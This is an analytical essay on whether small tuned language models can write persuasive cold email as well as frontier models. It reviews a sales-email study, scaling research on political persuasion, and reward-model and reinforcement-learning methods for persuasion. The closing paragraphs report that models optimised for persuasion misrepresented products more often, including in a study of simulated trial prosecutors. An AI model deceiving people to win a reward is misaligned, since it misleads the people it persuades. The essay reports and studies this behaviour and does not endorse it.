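Automatic image loading distorts open rates even in a well-run trial, and Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* confirms that it is on by default. Apple accounted for a little under half of the 1.1 billion opens behind Litmus' *What exactly is email client market share and why is it important?* (2026), and Litmus does not consider the privacy-protected opens reliable. Apple's share may be lower among sales prospects reading mail at work. MarTech's *Study finds iOS 15 is inflating email open rates* reports that average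 opens rose 3.5 per cent in 2021, the year the feature arrived, while clicks per open fell 3.6 per cent. *Engagement with health research summaries via digital communication to All of Us* reports that researchers who email health summaries to participants in All of Us, an American research programme, switched to click rates because of this distortion.

Clicks have a similar problem, which is worst for the kind of email SuperAGI sends. *Exploring the Impact of Nonhuman Interactions on Email Send Metrics* (2020), from the anti-abuse industry group M3AAWG, examined data from large and small email services. Automated scans affected click figures by less than 10 per cent for mail to consumers, but by 20 to 80 per cent for mail to businesses. Scans were more likely when recipients rarely engaged with the sender, as most recipients of cold email do. Senders cannot reliably remove the automated clicks,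 because the scanners imitate human behaviour to avoid detection by criminals.

Automated opens and clicks can be partly filtered out. Mailchimp's *About Bot Activity and Bot Filtering* warns customers that their open and click figures will drop significantly when they turn on its filter. At a hospital library in Winnipeg, Ostapyk, Askin and colleagues (2026) had to filter clicks by hand. In *When patrons “click” with the library’s literature searches*, they describe noticing clicks from countries where the library was unlikely to have users, attributing them to crawlers and mail programs checking links, and excluding the addresses responsible. Bhola and colleagues do not describe any filtering.

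If scanners add the same number of clicks to every model's total, they make the models look more alike than they are. For example, if two models have click-through rates of 3.5 and 2.5 per cent, and scanners account for 1.5 points of each, the human rates are 2.0 and 1.0 per cent. The better model draws twice as many human clicks, but the raw figures put it only 40 per cent ahead. Scanners may also click more often on one model's emails than another's. M3AAWG found more automated activity on mail with "aggressive" styling, such as emoticons in subject lines, so a model that writes pushier email could collect extra scanner clicks.

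A sender's reputation influences all three rates because it affects whether messages reach the inbox. M3AAWG's *Sender Best Common Practices* (2026) explains that filters can rely heavily on the record of the sending domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. It advises senders to increase volume from a new domain gradually, over about six weeks on average. A drop in opens or clicks may mean mail is going to junk folders. Bhola and colleagues do not say whether all twenty models' emails came from the same domains.

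The effect of a subject line is easily confused with the effect of the sending domain. In *Enhancing reach and effectiveness of recruitment through email*, Erwig, Call and colleagues (2026) tried three subject lines, in successive periods, on emails inviting 1,945 older American veterans to join a study. Recorded open rates ranged from 39 per cent for an appeal to help other veterans to 54 per cent for a plain official invitation, but the sending domain had changed partway through the trial. When the researchers adjusted for that change, the official invitation stayed first and the appeal moved from last to second.

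The campaign open rates also look oddly low. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose only from 35.2 per cent for a single email to 38.7 per cent for sequences averaging four steps, although the researchers label the figures as per lead. If opens were independent, 58 per cent of leads would open at least one of just two emails. People who ignore one email often ignore the next, and some steps were LinkedIn messages, but the increase still looks small. The rates may really be per message, in which case the share of leads who opened at least one message is higher than the study reports.

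Replies avoid most of these technical problems, but the study counts all replies equally. Its introduction names the positive reply rate as a goal, and its methods section lists unsubscribe, sign-up and conversion rates, but the results include none of these. On the generous reading, Claude received 144 replies in campaigns and the 12B model received 130, so a small difference in the number of irritated refusals could reverse the order for interested replies. Campaigns also send each recipient several emails, which makes an out-of-office notice more likely, so these notices may account for some of the apparent benefit of campaigns.

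### Errors and interests

Several details of the study contradict one another. The researchers say they chose small models of 1B to 8B parameters, but the largest is 12B and none is 8B. They describe how they fitted 14B models into memory, but no 14B model appears in the results. They also say their learning rates for full fine-tuning were 10 to 100 times lower than the LoRA rate, but the rates they list are 4 to 20 times lower.

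Bhola and colleagues contradict themselves about how they trained their models. They say they used the same training data and, where applicable, the same settings for full fine-tuning and LoRA. They then describe significantly different settings, and later say that full fine-tuning needs three to five times more data. These inconsistencies may be drafting slips, but if the fully tuned models did receive more examples, their advantage over the LoRA models may have little to do with the tuning method.

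The cost figures also conflict. The researchers say small models are 8 to 10 times cheaper per million tokens, but their costs per lead imply a difference of 16 times (the 12B model against GPT-4.1) to 167 times (a 1B model against Claude). Different amounts of text are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers probably calculated the costs per lead by multiplying prices by one assumed amount of text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet had the same list price, and their costs per lead agree to a hundredth of a cent. GPT-4o's list price and cost per lead were both 25 per cent above GPT-4.1's. Assuming about 8,900 tokens read and 11,600 written per lead, the list prices of the time reproduce all four frontier figures exactly.

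The timetable was also tight. Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet on 22 May 2025, and Bhola and colleagues submitted the study on 21 August. In those 13 weeks they had to collect and review the training emails from that model, tune the small models on them and run both live tests. A company with a working sales platform could do this, but the schedule left little time for late replies.

All the researchers work for SuperAGI, which benefits if cheap models can run its outreach software, and their data are not public. The commercial interest does not make the findings wrong, and the researchers concede that frontier models still have an advantage, especially in engaging, tailored writing. A field experiment in Berlin on deceptive email is a better-documented test of a small tuned model on real recipients.

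### Which conclusions survive

The study's main strength is that it measured replies from real prospects, which are better evidence about cold email than scores from a simulated customer or another language model. The results support the modest conclusion that small tuned models can get replies from strangers at rates in the same general range as frontier models of 2024 and 2025.

Comparing the models in groups gives firmer results than comparing them one by one. In campaigns, the four frontier models' reply rates averaged 1.4 points higher than those of the sixteen small ones, with a margin of error of 0.6 points if each model had 2,000 independent leads. Leaving out both versions of Llama 3.2 1B, which did much worse than the rest, reduces the lead to 1.1 points, still larger than the margin. The frontier models are therefore probably better than the small models as a group, but we can't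 tell from the data whether they are better than the 12B model. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 0.5 points when results were pooled, but the margin of error is also 0.5 points, so the difference is uncertain even before allowing for clustering or unequal training data.

The effect of model size has broader support. Within the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, the larger model had the higher response rate in all 20 comparisons between neighbouring sizes, across both tuning methods and both tests. Larger models in each family were also more factually accurate in web research. Some of this consistency is suspicious, because the smaller model should come out ahead about four times in ten when the true gap is 0.2 points, like that between the two smallest Qwen models, and each model is tested on 2,000 leads. Still, a general advantage for larger models is more credible than any exact figure for it.

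Small models are also clearly cheaper to run, whether by a factor of 10 or 100. The data are not good enough to rank models with similar scores, so the 12B model's narrow win over GPT-4o in campaigns is not evidence that it is better.

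## Is there a size below which persuasive writing collapses?

Bhola and colleagues believe small models run into a limit. They write that models below 3B parameters "tend to exhibit a sharper decline" on every measure, especially replies and opens, because these models are inherently limited in capturing the subtleties of personalised email. They suggest keeping such models for low-priority or high-volume work. If the limit is a fixed number of parameters, senders know how small a model they can use, and people who worry about fraud can largely ignore anything smaller.

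### Single emails

Researchers usually compare model sizes on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is a step of the same length, because a billion parameters is half of a 2B model but only a twelfth of a 12B model. A threshold at 3B would appear on that scale as a bend, with response rates falling gently as models shrink from 12B to 3B and steeply below that.

Bhola and colleagues did not fit a curve to their results. The calculation that follows is not theirs, though it uses their single-email response rates. Let N be a model's advertised size in billions of parameters, x = log2 N, and y its response rate in per cent. The best-fitting straight line has

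slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are averages over the eight models. The slope is 5.38 / 10.46 = 0.51 for LoRA and 4.39 / 10.46 = 0.42 for full fine-tuning, and the lines are

LoRA: y = 4.07 + 0.51 log2 N

Full fine-tuning: y = 4.67 + 0.42 log2 N

Each doubling of size therefore goes with about half a point more replies under LoRA and four-tenths of a point under full fine-tuning.

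| Model | LoRA, actual (%) | LoRA, line (%) | Full, actual (%) | Full, line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

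Straight lines fitted to the logarithm of N explain 94 per cent of the variation in response rates for LoRA and 92 per cent for full fine-tuning. Lines fitted to N itself explain 78 and 72 per cent. The study's figures are suspiciously regular, so the lines might fit the raw counts less closely.

There is no visible break at 3B. Lines fitted separately to the two halves of the table are steeper below 3B, at 0.54 points per doubling against 0.44 for LoRA, and 0.61 against 0.33 for full fine-tuning. But the four models below 3B span less than one doubling, so the margin of error on their slopes is at least one point. The Gemma models give a cleaner test because they share a developer and a generation. With LoRA, they lost 0.50 points per halving between 12B and 4B, and 0.45 between 4B and 1B. With full fine-tuning, they lost 0.32 and 0.40. The two Llama models differ by 0.7 to 0.8 points per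 halving and the two Qwen3 models by 0.2 to 0.3, so the slope depends more on the model family than on any break at 3B. Open rates give even less support for a collapse. With LoRA, they range only from 26.1 to 28.9 per cent, and the 3B model has the highest rate.

Bhola and colleagues are right in the sense that each billion parameters matters more in a small model. On the LoRA line, going from 12B to 11B lowers the score by 0.06 points, while going from 2B to 1B lowers it by 0.51. Any logarithmic relationship has this property, so it does not mean that something fails at 3B.

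The straight line cannot continue indefinitely in either direction, so the 1B to 12B range is probably the middle of an S-shaped curve, with a collapse somewhere below it and a plateau above. The LoRA line reaches zero replies at about 4 million parameters, but a model would stop writing usable email well before it was that small. At 100B, the minimum size Bhola and colleagues give for the frontier models, both lines predict a response rate of about 7.5 per cent, while the best frontier model got 6.5 per cent. The comparison is rough because the frontier models were not tuned for the task, but a small model trained to imitate their emails is unlikely to do much better than they do.

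### One model's failure in campaigns

One model, Llama 3.2 1B, collapsed in the agentic test. It drew replies from only 2.5 per cent of leads with LoRA and 3.2 per cent with full fine-tuning, well below its single-email rates. A line through the other seven models rises by 0.35 percentage points per doubling of model size under either tuning method. For a 1B model, it predicts 4.8 per cent with LoRA and 5.3 per cent with full fine-tuning, which are exactly the rates Gemma 3 1B achieved. If each model had 2,000 leads, the gap between the two 1B models is more than three standard errors under both methods, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

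The other figures for Llama 3.2 1B are puzzling because opens fell along with replies, but clicks rose by 0.4 points, much as they did for the other models. If the emails had become incoherent, clicks should have fallen too, unless security scanners made many of them. A problem with the sending accounts could explain the drop in opens, but not why people who opened the emails also replied less often.

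Context length doesn't explain well why Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B had trouble. They could read 8,000 and 16,000 tokens at a time, respectively, while the Qwen models and Llama 3.2 3B ran campaigns successfully with an 8,000-token limit. Age doesn't explain it either, because Qwen2 1.5B is older and its response rate went up.

Errors may have compounded. A campaign involves many small tasks, such as picking a useful fact from the research notes, remembering what the last message said and answering a reply. A model that handles each task acceptably 95 per cent of the time gets through ten of them about 60 per cent of the time, but at 85 per cent per task this falls to about 20 per cent. Two models that perform similarly on a single email can therefore perform very differently over a sequence. Compounding would make a collapse more likely on longer tasks, but it would not show that models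 collapse at 1B, since another 1B model did the same work and followed the trend.

### A test across a wider range of sizes

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested a much wider range of sizes in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, from 70 million parameters to several hundred billion. Of their 24 models, 22 were open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters from five families, including Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. The other two were the frontier models GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose developers had not disclosed their sizes. The researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for both and found similar results when they assumed a trillion or more. They used LoRA to train every open-weight model on the same 10,000 general instructions and answers, so that differences in tuning would not look like differences in size.

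Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college or adding restrictions at the border. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to three groups. About three-quarters read one message from a model, 5 per cent read one written by a person, and 20 per cent read nothing. Everyone then rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. A message's effect is the difference in average agreement between people who read it and people who read nothing.

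A model of average size moved readers 5.77 points towards its position. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of size (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.87), or 0.87 points per doubling and 2.9 points for a tenfold increase. The slope varied between issues with a standard deviation of 0.87 points, so size mattered much more for some issues than for others.

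Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that frontier models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The slope alone does not support this, because it implies a gap of 2.9 points for a tenfold difference in size, which is half the average effect. Direct comparisons between models are better evidence. The slope implies that a 7B model should trail a 300B one by 4.7 points, but neither frontier model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5 7B, and Llama 2 13B also came close. Only about 350 people read messages from each of the smaller models, so these comparisons could have missed a gap of a few points. Still, they suggest that the gains from size shrink faster among the largest models than a logarithmic line predicts.

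The journal version of the study, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tests this by comparing five curves. The best fit by the main measure was a log-logistic curve, which in its usual form is

agreement = L + (U − L) / (1 + (M/N)^k)

Here L is the floor, U is the plateau, and M is the model size at which performance is halfway between them. The exponent k sets how abruptly performance rises. A small k means it rises gradually over a wide range of sizes, while a large k means almost all the improvement happens near M, which is what people mean by a size threshold.

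The S-shaped curve fitted best, but only slightly. Its average error in predicting a model left out of the fit was 1.40 points, against 1.47 for the logarithmic line, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. But forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. On the S-shaped curve, a model with 30 trillion parameters would be 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. On a power law, which fitted slightly worse, larger future models could gain as much as 5 points.

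### Why coherence produces a floor and a plateau

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for a feature of the messages that could explain why larger models did better. Task completion significantly predicted how persuasive a model was, while length, readability, variety of vocabulary, moral language and emotional language did not. The task completion score gave a message one point each for legible English, staying on the topic and arguing the assigned side. GPT-4 scored the messages, after agreeing with the researchers' own ratings 96 per cent of the time on a sample of 200.

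The researchers estimated that models averaging 2 or less out of 3 for task completion were entirely unpersuasive. Persuasiveness rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and the frontier models scored a perfect 3. When the researchers adjusted for task completion, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

A simple example shows how this creates both a floor and a plateau. Suppose a competent message moves readers 7 points and a failed one moves nobody. A model that writes competently half the time has an average effect of 3.5 points, one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has 6.3, and one that never fails has 7. A model that cannot do the task at all has no effect, so shrinking it further changes nothing. Once a model always succeeds, a larger one helps only if it also writes better arguments.

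According to the 2024 preprint, task completion appears to account for the advantage of larger models. In the journal version, this is only a possibility. Task completion scores were not randomly assigned, so they could be a proxy for some other quality that improves with model size. The scale is also coarse, since a dull but correct argument and a brilliant one both get 3.

If this explanation is right, response rates in the SuperAGI study should have been flat from 1B to 12B, because every model could presumably write legible English about the right product. Instead they rose with every doubling in size. The most likely reason is that cold email is a harder task to complete, which moves the plateau towards larger models. The message must use the recipient's details correctly, connect them to the product and ask for something reasonable. Even the 12B model made factual errors in its web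 research, so it could still improve on one of these requirements.

### From agreement to replies

A plateau in political persuasion does not guarantee one in cold email, because the experiment measured a different outcome. Its participants had agreed to take part, had the message in front of them and reported their opinions immediately after reading it. Every reader's opinion counted towards the average. A cold email must get a stranger's attention and then persuade that person to act, and about 95 per cent of recipients never do.

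Small differences in persuasion can matter more when the outcome is rare. Suppose recipients' inclination to reply follows a bell curve and the 5 per cent most inclined to reply do so. An email that raises everyone's inclination by a tenth of a standard deviation would lift the response rate to about 6.1 per cent, or about a fifth more replies. In an opinion survey, the same shift would be hard to detect without a large sample. Replies could therefore keep rising with model size after average agreement appears to have levelled off.

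Hackenburg and colleagues expect their findings to apply to single messages, including emails, if the model has not been tuned to persuade and has no information about the reader. The SuperAGI models meet neither condition. For cold email, the curve may have the same shape but rise and level off at different model sizes.

### How quickly small models improve

All the models in the 2024 experiment are now old. The finding that 7B parameters were nearly enough is weak evidence of how large a model has to be in late 2026, because developers keep improving models of a given size through better training data, longer training and design changes.

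Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure the rate of improvement. They trained a series of small reference models and used them to estimate how performance depends on size under one fixed recipe. For any other model, they then asked how large a reference model would need to be to perform as well, and divided that by the model's actual size:

capability density = equivalent reference size / actual size

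A 4B model that performs like an 8B reference model has a density of 2. Across 29 open-weight models, the highest density so far doubled about every 3.3 months. An update covering 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 put the figure at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. For example, Xiao and colleagues report that MiniCPM-1 2.4B, from February 2024, matched or beat Mistral 7B, released about four months earlier. They work at Tsinghua and the company ModelBest, which develop the MiniCPM models, so they have an interest in the measure.

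The measure covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, but not persuasion, and Xiao and colleagues note that the rate depends on the benchmarks chosen. Doubling every 3.5 months for three years would also shrink the model needed for a given task more than a thousandfold, which is implausible. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, illustrates the same law with a 7B model of 2026 matching a 70B model of 2023, a tenfold reduction over three years, or one doubling every 11 months. A cold email model that matches Gemma 3 12B, which Google released in March 2025, would need about 0.2B parameters in December 2026 at the faster rate and about 3B at the slower one.

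Li also shows that models have hardly become more compact at storing facts. He asked models 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year a particular museum opened, which a model must have stored because it cannot work them out. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the densing law implied about 1.3 points. Better methods can fit reasoning and fluent writing into fewer parameters, but arbitrary facts still take up space.

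Cold email depends mainly on the skills that smaller models retain well, because the brief and the research notes supply the facts. A model writing about health policy from memory, as in the political experiment, depends more on the facts it has stored. The model size needed for cold email should therefore fall faster than the size needed for persuasion from memory.

A more practical measure is how long frontier performance takes to reach ordinary hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that a single high-end gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warns that the true lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

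Epoch AI's data include ratings from LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. These votes are closer to a test of persuasive writing than a mathematics test is, but they measure which answer people prefer, not whether people reply to a message. Mistral 7B, from autumn 2023, is rated 1,113, and Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, is rated 1,225. By the usual formula, voters would prefer the newer model about two times in three, although the two are almost the same size. Claude 3 Opus, one of the two frontier models in the political experiment, is rated 1,322. A July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B is rated 1,382 and fits on one gaming graphics card.

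### Small models in late 2026

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only about 3 billion of roughly 30 billion parameters. Many of the strongest small models now work this way, so a size threshold would have to specify whether it counts total or active parameters. The total count determines how much memory a model needs, and Li found that it predicts factual knowledge better than the active count does. The active count largely determines speed and running cost, and Hackenburg and colleagues used it as their measure of size.

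On 2 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model with fewer than 4 billion active parameters was MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, according to the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026). It has 15 billion parameters, so it would take up about 7.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and it uses 2.77 billion of them per token. It scored 11 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B scored 6 with about eleven times as many active parameters. K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B, which has more than twice as many total parameters as MiniCPM5, scored 14.

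Other small models appeared within weeks of these, so the ranking may already have changed. Malte, Chhabra and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB*, describe a model that NVIDIA built by further training Google's Gemma 4 E4B. The new model beat Gemma 4 E4B on average across 21 benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, with 3.8 billion active parameters, had been released by 4 December, according to SnipVote's *Welcome Qwen 4* (2026).

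Small models remain far behind on difficult work. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 31 on the same index and matched Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). On narrow tasks the gap can disappear or reverse. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, trained small models to identify relationships in text, such as who founded which company. A tuned 0.5B model scored 0.83 out of 1 on general texts, compared with 0.69 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The frontier models had only a minimal prompt and no examples, which favoured the tuned model. But size also mattered little among the tuned models, where a larger version was only marginally better in the cleanest comparison within one family.

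### A threshold of task and date

The evidence supports a minimum size that varies with the difficulty of the task and how recent the model is, rather than a fixed one. Every task must have some minimum, because a model that cannot stay on topic persuades nobody. For a single cold email, the minimum was below 1B parameters by 2025, since all the 1B models drew replies at 60 per cent or more of Claude 4 Sonnet's rate. For a campaign of several steps, it was close to 1B, since one model of that size failed and another did not. Both minimums have probably fallen since, though nobody has repeated either test with newer small models.

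Models of different sizes trained on the same data would test the effect of size better than the SuperAGI study's models, which came from different developers and had different release dates. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) presents six open models ranging from 0.9B to 375B parameters, four of which share the same training text and recipe. Performance across those four changes consistently with size, but the published comparisons cover reasoning, coding and office work. If parameter count sets a lasting limit, it is most likely on stored knowledge, and a sender can get around much of that limit by giving the model good notes. A weaker model that wins fewer replies may still be worth using if its messages cost much less to write.

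## Can training for persuasion make up for small size?

Bhola and colleagues trained their small models to copy emails that reviewers had approved, regardless of whether anyone had replied to them. A developer can instead train a model on the results its messages get, such as clicks, replies or changes of mind. In political conversations, this approach has made a model of 8 billion parameters perform as well as a frontier model, although it needed a frontier model's help.

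### From copying examples to pursuing results

Imitation makes the example texts more probable, whether or not they worked. Training on outcomes needs a score for each text, called a reward. A sender cannot email thousands of people every time the model tries a new sentence, so developers usually train a reward model on past results to stand in for the recipients. A common method uses pairs of texts in which A did better than B. It adjusts the scores r so that the predicted probability

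P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

is as high as possible across the pairs.

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the writing model unchanged. The writing model produces several candidates, and the sender uses the one with the highest score. Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune the writing model on the winning texts, which is still imitation, but of examples chosen by their results. In reinforcement learning, the model writes, the reward model scores the text, and the training program makes high-scoring text more probable. The quantity to maximise is typically

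average reward − β × (drift from the original model)

The second term discourages the model from drifting into strange text that scores well only because the reward model is imperfect.

Choosing among candidates adds almost nothing if they are nearly identical, however accurate the reward model is. Suppose the candidates' true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with those effects. Picking the highest-scoring of 12 candidates then adds 1.63 × ρ × s on average, and picking the highest-scoring of 20 adds 1.87 × ρ × s. Even with a correlation of only 0.2, choosing from 12 candidates adds about a third of a standard deviation.

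### Size and training in political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how both model size and training affect persuasion, in a study of 76,977 adults in the UK. Most participants talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. As in the 2024 experiment, the researchers measured persuasion in points of agreement, this time compared with people who had no such conversation.

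The researchers measured a model's scale by the computation used in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of text. They estimated this computation as roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of text. Llama 3 8B is more than twice as large as Qwen1.5 14B by this measure, because Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained the Qwen model on 4 trillion.

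| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computation, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the computation, later training held constant | 1.83 |
| Imitating successful conversations (Llama models) | 0.26, not significant |
| Reward model choosing each reply (Llama models) | 2.32 |
| Reward model choosing each reply (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, against a basic prompt | 2.29 |
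| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Conversation instead of one written message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

Scale clearly increased persuasiveness when the researchers gave every open-weight model the same further training, on 100,000 general conversations. A tenfold increase in computation added between 1.42 and 2.25 points (95 per cent interval). The researchers found no reliable relationship between scale and persuasiveness among models that developers had tuned in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which was presumably the same size. That is more than the 3.2 points that a hundredfold increase in computation would add on the overall trend.

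The researchers tested training for persuasion on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B. For imitation, they fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. For outcome-based selection, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far the participant's opinion would move. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one.

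Selection raised Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 8.6. The average gain for the two Llama models was 2.32 points. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase in computation, a gain that large would otherwise take about 18 times as much computation. Llama 3.1 405B used about 51 times as much computation as the 8B model, so selection made up for much of the difference in size.

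Imitation may have failed because one person's change of mind is a noisy measure of a conversation's quality. Many of the 9,000 chosen conversations probably succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of conversations can average out much of that noise.

The SuperAGI models also learned by imitation, so their response rates may understate what models of 1B to 12B parameters can achieve. How much more they could achieve is uncertain, because the Llama models in the political study had received only generic conversational training. Commercial models, which had much more training, gained far less from selection. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies varied less, so choosing among them with a reward model helped less. A small model that is already carefully tuned might also gain less than 2.32 points.

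Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found the opposite pattern with single written texts. They showed 835 Americans arguments on ten issues, mostly written by versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over a version without persuasion training. Further training to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added only 0.03. With about 175 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.2, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Both stages also used the same data, so the second provided little new information. The researchers did not preregister the study. Its results give reason to doubt that training on outcomes always beats imitation, regardless of the quality of the outcome data.

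### A small writer with a large judge

In the political study, fine-tuning Llama had no reliable effect on persuasion. The improvement came from the reward model, a tuned version of the frontier model GPT-4o, which scored a dozen drafts at every turn. Kobi Hackenburg nevertheless says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

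That arrangement makes little financial sense for cold email. At GPT-4o's list prices, a token it wrote cost four times as much as a token it read. Suppose a brief has 800 tokens and an email has 200. If GPT-4o reads the brief and writes the email, the cost equals that of reading 1,600 tokens. To judge 12 candidates, it has to read 12,000 tokens, or 3,200 if it reads the brief only once. The sender would therefore pay at least twice as much for GPT-4o to judge the candidates as for it to write the email. To save money, the sender would have to use a small judge or use the judge only during training.

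A small model trained to choose between subject lines can make emails more effective. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that the neighbourhood social network Nextdoor built for its notification emails. Nextdoor had used the first few words of a member's post as the subject line. Replacing them with subject lines from ChatGPT reduced visits to the site by 2.8 to 6.5 per cent, depending on the prompt. The researchers then trained the smallest GPT-3 model on about 50,000 comparisons of click-through rates and had it choose between the original subject line and ChatGPT's. Visits rose to 1 per cent above their original level.

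The judge picked the better subject line only 67 per cent of the time, and a larger GPT-3 model was no more accurate. Fine-tuning a small model to write the subject lines did not clearly help, because the model mostly copied the post's opening words. Nextdoor's recipients were existing members, so the result may not apply to strangers. Still, subject lines take little compute to generate and judge, and they may have been the weak point of the small SuperAGI models.

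### Training a 7B model on Facebook clicks

Meta has tested outcome-based training in a live commercial product, its Text Generation tool, which suggests variations on an advertiser's text and lets the advertiser decide which to use. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, compared two versions of Llama 2 Chat 7B for this tool. One was trained to imitate ads rewritten by a larger model and by human contractors. The other, AdLlama, was also trained with reinforcement learning based on clicks.

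The reward model was trained on about 7 million pairs of human-written ads. The two ads in a pair had the same image, title and target audience, so the wording was the main reason for a difference in clicks. The model predicted the better ad in only about 57 per cent of new pairs, where guessing would get 50. The researchers also had to stop the reinforcement learning early, because if it ran too long, the reward model's scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant.

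Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one of the two models for ten weeks in early 2024. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 per cent higher click-through rate, at about 3.3 per cent of views compared with 3.1 per cent. The 95 per cent interval implied by the standard error runs from 0.7 to 13 per cent, so the benefit could be very small or about twice the estimate.

Some of the gain may have come from the number of ads rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 per cent more ad variations, and Facebook's delivery system shows the best-performing variations more often. Having more variations could therefore raise clicks even if the average ad were no better. All the researchers work or worked for Meta, and they did not test a frontier model.

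Unlike the political study, however, the trial used its reward model only during training, and the finished 7B model wrote the ads on its own. Jiang and colleagues expect the method to extend to personalised email campaigns. If it raised replies to cold email by the same proportion, the reply rate of the fully tuned 12B model in the SuperAGI study would rise from 6.1 to 6.5 per cent, matching Claude 4 Sonnet. Nobody has tested whether it would, and a frontier model might also gain from the same training.

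### Simulated readers

Much of the other research uses a model in place of the audience, which makes outcome data easier to collect but less trustworthy. An early example is *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024), from Adobe. The researchers collected 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets. In each pair, the same company had posted both tweets within 45 days of each other, and one had received many more likes. They trained small models to turn the weaker tweet into the stronger one and to do related tasks, such as predicting likes.

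The best 13B models had average ratings of about 1,300 on a chess-style scale, compared with 1,251 for GPT-4o and 1,213 for GPT-4. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57 per cent of comparisons. The judge was another 13B model, which the researchers had trained on the same collection of tweets, including the test examples, so it may have favoured models that had learned the same patterns. Size still mattered, since the tuned 7B model scored only 1,099.

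El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had 8B models write competing sales pitches for electronics, then fine-tuned the models on the pitches that simulated buyers preferred. One version of Llama 3.1 8B was also trained to predict the buyers' comments. The simulated buyers chose its pitches over the original model's 55.9 per cent of the time. Human raters, used to check the simulation, did so in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent). Qwen3 8B barely improved under the same training.

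The trained models also misdescribed products more often. For the version of Llama tested on people, the share of pitches with a misrepresentation rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger increase under reinforcement learning. Its models played prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey, and the only substantial reward was for changing a simulated juror's belief.

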